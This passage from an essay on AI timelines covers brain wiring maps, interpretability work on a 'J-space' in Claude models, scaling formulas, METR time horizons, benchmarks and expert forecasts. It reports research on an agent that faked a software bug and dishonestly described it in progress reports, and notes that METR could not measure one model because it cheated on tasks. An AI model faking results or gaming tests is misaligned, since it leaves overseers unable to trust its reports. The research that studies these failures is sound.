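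*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* explains that anatomy alone does not show how strong a connection is, how quickly it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. If two neurons excite each other, their activity can build up, but if one inhibits the other, the same connections can damp it down. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* could interpret only 40 per cent of the worm's three-neuron patterns, because scientists had too little data on which connections excite and which inhibit. Fly maps have similar gaps. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* notes that they miss direct electrical links between neurons, and that they show one moment in wiring that probably changes with age, mating and feeding.

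The forum post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a simulation of the whole fly brain built from its wiring, but with very simple model neurons and no body. Scientists would need recordings of real brains to check and improve such models. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists can now record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. Even so, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that nobody has recorded the full brain of any organism neuron by neuron. The report describes faithful copies of fly-sized brains as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as a male fly's.

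Neuroscience is a long way from explaining human intelligence, so anyone who thinks machine intelligence requires that explanation has good reason to expect a long wait.

### Looking inside trained networks

Trained networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every number in them, change one and run the network again. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for patterns that a model is ready to put into words.

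A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called an activation. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in its activation would alter the activation at the final layer, either at the same point in the text or later. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ change at this layer).

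If you multiply an activation by J and decode the result the way the model normally decodes its final layer, you get a list of words the model is inclined to produce sooner or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested whether the model used the patterns by replacing one with another and watching the output. The table shows some of the results.

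| Task | Pattern removed → pattern added | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 became 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France → China | Paris became Beijing |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish became French |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | None, as the text went on in Spanish |

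The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model must have used it as an intermediate step. The last two rows show that the model can use the same fact in different ways, some of which bypass the J-space. These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero.

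Nobody designed the J-space, which emerged during training. It resembles the workspace described by the global workspace theory of the brain, in which people can talk and reason about a piece of information once the brain has broadcast it to many of its specialised parts. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop that theory, and their colleagues call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They also note that the J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, though many overlap, while human working memory holds three or four items. They add that it mostly lacks the looping signals that sustain a thought in the brain. Anthropic was studying its own product, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on another model.

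This is knowledge about how a trained model reasons, but far from an account of intelligence. The method finds only concepts named by a single word or part of a word, and it doesn't show how the model combines them. Nobody can make sense of some of its word lists. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a pattern to enter the J-space, and cannot predict whether an unfamiliar task will use the J-space.

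The order of events fits LeCun's view. Developers built the model first, and researchers then found structure in it that they could compare with a theory of the brain. A theory of intelligence might eventually come from studying such machines, as Carnot's theory came from thinking about steam engines.

### Predicting what training will produce

A good theory of training would say in advance what a network will be able to do. Developers have part of one. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

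error ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

Here N is how many adjustable numbers the network has, D is the number of words or word fragments in its training text, and the error measures how badly the network predicts the next word or fragment. Making N ten times larger cuts the middle term by a little more than half. Developers use formulas like this to plan expensive training runs. Like the Wrights' table, the formulas are useful summaries of measurements, and researchers still disagree about why the numbers come out as they do.

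The formula predicts only the average error. It can't be used to tell whether a small drop, which might come from better grammar or from learning to add, reflects one or the other. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted both the final error of its GPT-4 model and its score on some programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But GPT-4 did well on another test that models had been failing more often as they got larger. Gurnee and colleagues likewise do not know when in training the J-space appears, or whether smaller models have one.

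Developers can sometimes extend a trend for an ability they already measure, but they have no established theory for predicting which new abilities training will produce. Timelines are therefore uncertain in both directions, because nobody can show from theory whether a larger model will reach human level.

### When only a theory will do

A sceptic can accept all this and still expect progress to stop. Methods that nobody understands might produce a lot of progress and then fail for reasons that trial and error cannot uncover. Mitchell noted in 2021 that researchers still did not fully understand why deep networks make unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data.

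The Atlantic telegraph is a good precedent for this. Shorter undersea cables had worked, but the physicist William Thomson calculated that signal delay grows with the square of a cable's length, because the wire's resistance and the charge it stores both increase with length and their effects multiply. The delay in a 2,000-mile cable is therefore 10,000 times that in a 20-mile one. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected the theory and applied about 2,000 volts to the 1858 cable, which was already faulty, and this probably destroyed it. The 1866 cable had nearly three times as much copper per mile and used Thomson's instruments. It carried about eight words a minute, while the 1858 cable had taken hours to send a short message.

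In that case the theory already existed when the cable failed. A missing theory would delay AI by decades only if more computation, data and testing could not fix some failures, and the theory that could fix them came slowly.

Such failures could stop progress short of the goal. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the steps of a task, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls to a half at 69 steps. If it makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of steps, its chance falls to a half at about 690 steps. The system can do longer and longer tasks if training keeps reducing the error rate. But if some mistakes have a cause that training cannot remove, and the rate never falls below 0.5 per cent, the system will always be more likely to fail than succeed at tasks of more than about 138 steps, and many human projects take thousands.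 This limit disappears if the system can notice and correct its own mistakes, as people do.

The sceptic's case would be stronger if models kept making the same kinds of mistakes over several generations despite large increases in computing power, if error rates on long tasks stopped falling, or if scores kept rising on familiar tests but not on new kinds of problem. It would be weaker if ordinary training reduced these failures, or if models became good at catching their own errors. Brooks's stop sign example provides a more specific test. He thought people would have to build in colour constancy, so a network that learned from data alone to read damaged signs as reliably as a driver would be evidence against his view.

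Researchers could also weaken the case by finding the theory quickly. Gurnee and colleagues report an example. If a model reasons with patterns for things it might say, then changing what it would say about its own conduct should change how it behaves. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupts a task and asks it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real. When they removed the patterns related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The test was small and graded by an AI system, but a partial theory suggested a repair and helped show why it worked.

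## Whether progress was slow, and what the record shows by late 2026

The argument from slow progress assumes that progress was slow. It was plainly slow in years, but years are a crude measure of progress. An AI researcher in 1975 had a computer about as powerful as an insect's nervous system, while one in 2025 could rent thousands of chips, each with more computing power than some estimates give for the human brain. Fusion researchers could measure rapid progress with the triple product during decades when fusion generated no electricity. AI has no measure as good as that, but it has several that are better than counting years.

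### Computers as weak as insects

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, studied under John McCarthy in the early 1970s. McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough for human-level intelligence. But Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his mainframe could not even combine the images from two cameras in real time, a small part of what a nervous system does. By 1978 he was arguing in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow, and that this made some problems look impossibly hard and sent researchers in the wrong direction.

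He later based his estimate on the retina, because people know roughly what it does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec reasoned that if the whole brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, a computer would need to run 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second to match it. That assumption is very uncertain, and his estimate was already a hundred times as high as his first one.

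| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When he thought people could have them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Later estimates are similar but very uncertain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

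From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers worked with computers that ran about a million instructions per second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calls this the long stall. Computing power got much cheaper, but the budget for each machine fell just as fast. In the mid-1960s researchers used computers that cost $10 million, and by the late 1980s they used $10,000 workstations that were no faster.

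Chess was the main exception, because computer companies paid for special machines. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov with the equivalent of about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain. This supports his argument better than the retina does, since it compares a problem that got more computing power with others that didn't. The comparison is imperfect because chess suits brute calculation unusually well.

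If no computer before 1990 could have matched a person, the failures of that period are not evidence of how hard the missing ideas are, and almost half of the seventy years do not support the argument.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card for video games that does about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. But he also thought that computing power determined how quickly machines would become intelligent, and installing this card does not make a computer intelligent.

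Progress may have been slow partly because finding a good program takes more computation than running it. A brain doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would do about 10²³ in thirty years. Few AI systems used that much computation in training before GPT-3, which used about three times as much in 2020. Developers may need far more than the brain's thirty-year total, because a newborn starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

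Foresight Institute's *A brief history of AI* goes further than Moravec, arguing that most of the twentieth century's work on machine intelligence was the invention and improvement of the computer, which nobody could call a failure. This is fair if weak computers were what held AI back. The post also claims that the remaining work could easily take only a decade once somebody decides to do it, but gives no good reason to believe this.

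### Most of the trying is recent

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since about 2010. If the total for all models has grown fourfold a year, three-quarters of all the training computation in history took place in the last twelve months, and about 1 part in 270 million (4¹⁴) took place before late 2012, fourteen years ago.

This exaggerates how little people tried before 2012, because a billion times as much computation does not mean a billion times as many attempts. Counting tenfold steps is fairer, much as Davidson counted percentage increases. The Perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, took somewhat under a million calculations to train. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ in 2012, and the largest models of 2025 took about a billion times more than AlexNet. Training computation therefore grew by roughly twelve tenfold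 steps in the 55 years up to AlexNet and nine in the 13 years after it.

Even on this more cautious count, over two-fifths of the increase came in about a fifth of the time.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of recent progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses what a model can do as the length of a task for a person. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

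chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

| Model | Release or test | 50 per cent time horizon |
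|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years, doubling every four or five months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so the pace seems to have increased. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models.

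The last two figures are also very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026 METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

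A steady doubling may not mean steady progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens simple extrapolation, but it doesn't make recent progress look slow, because the leading models made the harder jump more recently.

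METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

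### Other measures

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It adjusts for how hard each test is, so it can compare models that were given different tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch finds that it has risen faster since 2024.

The points have no natural meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. At a recent rate of about 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months. The two measures roughly agree, though they draw on similar kinds of test.

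Benchmarks now quickly become too easy to tell the best models apart. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10 to 25 per cent during 2025. In July of that year Epoch added a still harder tier, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

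ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether models can cope with something new. It puts a model into small, game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model has to explore, learn how the environment works, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every environment. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July.

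In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep notes. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Even the lower figure is a large rise in six months on a test meant to expose what machines lacked.

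In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. A newsletter is also weak evidence for so large a claim. If the proof holds up, it will satisfy Simon's 1957 prediction about an important new theorem far better than the Robbins problem did.

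AI may also be speeding up its own progress. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research.

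Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

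### How often is good enough?

A system that succeeds half the time is often not much use unless somebody checks its work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon at 80 per cent success was only 27 minutes, about a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent. Many jobs need a success rate of at least 99 per cent. The model's horizon at that level would be about seven seconds if METR's curve held that far, or about four minutes if the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure them. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate.

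Running a model several times does not always help. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that always fails at certain tasks has some specific weakness, and someone who relies on it needs to know in advance which tasks those are.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that software can score every task, that few penalize mistakes, and that none involve working with or against others. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that the sample was biased. METR concedes much of this. It says its times are those of a newcomer without background knowledge, and that AI systems do much worse when people judge all of their work than when software checks whether it passes a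 test.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, praised the care METR took with its tasks, but argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the graph rests on a flawed premise because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person minutes and a computer almost no time, while tying a shoelace takes a person seconds and is still hard for a robot. His objection is a good reason not to infer that a model with a 16-hour horizon in programming can do any 16-hour job. It is weaker against comparisons of models on the same tasks, because newer models solve many that older ones could not.

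The best evidence on real work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimated how often the company's agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

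Naam, who thinks the popular charts badly overstate what AI can do, used such data to calculate the length of real research tasks that agents complete successfully 80 per cent of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and, after a generous adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark trends were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

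A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's pace but much longer at the pace Naam finds. But his result depends heavily on the 80 per cent standard. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at that lower success rate the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. Agents may therefore be getting better quickly at hard tasks while remaining unreliable at easy ones, and both sides can find support in the same data. OpenAI estimated the task lengths and judged the results itself.

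METR's November tests suggest that agents still do badly at work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and reward works best when software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Judgment, such as choosing which research to do next, is harder to train this way and is a large part of many jobs.

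### What language models may lack

Other sceptics think language models leave basic problems unsolved, and that better scores therefore do not bring human-level machine intelligence much closer. One such problem is continual learning. A person in a new job gets better at it with experience. Developers normally leave a language model's internal numbers fixed after release, so although the model can keep notes or reread earlier text, experience does not change the network itself.

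People also learn from far fewer examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, started by imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each would take more than eighteen years to play without a break. The program then needed a great deal of practice against itself to reach the highest rank.

Yann LeCun makes a related argument about training data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the roughly two million fibres that connect the eyes to the brain each carry a byte per second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model is trained on a comparable amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data, so that they can predict the results of their actions and plan. In a September 2026 interview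 with the French magazine *Alliancy*, he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

These are real differences between models and people, but it is less clear that a machine has to learn as people do. A model can read more than any person could, and developers can copy what it learns to millions of computers. Notes may also be an adequate substitute for some kinds of continual learning. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model was a step change both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learned to solve them. Launch pages tend to include favorable quotes, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores support him, and they are evidence against the claim that language models have made no progress on unfamiliar problems. However, they provide little evidence about whether models can learn on the job over months.

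Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was new, gives a more general reason for caution, which is that people have to solve one part of some problems before they can see the next. Engineers had to keep a self-driving car in its lane before they could find out that people would put traffic cones on its bonnet, or that it might drive into wet concrete. The field can therefore advance while the work known to remain shrinks only slightly.

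Sixteen years of impressive work on self-driving cars before that post fit this account well, but the post's specific examples have held up less well. According to the post, language models did well only at tasks a person could do in a few minutes, in one pass and without revision, and this was a reason to expect a wait of decades. By 2026, models were completing programming tasks that take people hours of testing and correction. Receding goals are a good reason to add time to a forecast, but the post gives no way to work out how much.

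### Forecasts in 2026

Recent forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different machines in mind. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for the same odds was 2060.

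But when the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two milestones should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The answers are 69 years apart, slightly longer than AI research had existed at the time, so neither exact date deserves much weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks about a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car.

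| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI Impacts' survey (all tasks) | Late 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | Spring 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 |

The condition in the second and third rows excludes the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. The experts gave about an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed by 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus users have changed their forecasts a lot since 2020, when they expected such a system around the middle of the century or later.

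The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, described AI systems surpassing people in 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for AI that develops software almost unaided and July 2034 for AI far more intelligent than people, about four years later than before. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged in February 2026 that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and put AGI between 2029 and 2032.

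After METR's report on Anthropic that November, the group moved its dates earlier again. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction is right but disagrees with the group about 2027, putting the chance that AI can do all AI research by the end of that year not far below 50 per cent. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift such dates a lot. The group's forecast moved four years later in one winter and earlier again the next autumn, so it is probably less precise than dates given to the month suggest.

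### What is left of the premise

Progress was slow for much of the period before 2012, when researchers had weak computers and comparatively little training data. Since then it has been fast on most measures people have kept. Those who expect a long wait can no longer support their view by saying that little has happened, as Brooks more plausibly could in 2018.

Sceptics can still say that the field is taking the wrong approach, like climbing a tree to reach the Moon. Dreyfus thought the lack of progress showed that researchers were near the top of the tree. Sceptics now have to explain why the field can progress this quickly without getting closer to machine intelligence, and the best explanations are that models fall short in judgment, reliability and learning on the job. These explanations are more specific than a count of years, and researchers can test them. They will look much weaker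 if models start to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, or to improve at a job over months as a new employee does.

Nobody yet knows how to use these measures to work out how far off machine intelligence is. A working life is about 80,000 hours, a little more than twelve doublings from METR's 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, reaching it would take about four years. But a system that could complete 80,000-hour programming projects half the time might still be unable to run a school, and one with a much shorter horizon might be able to do most of the research needed to build its successor.
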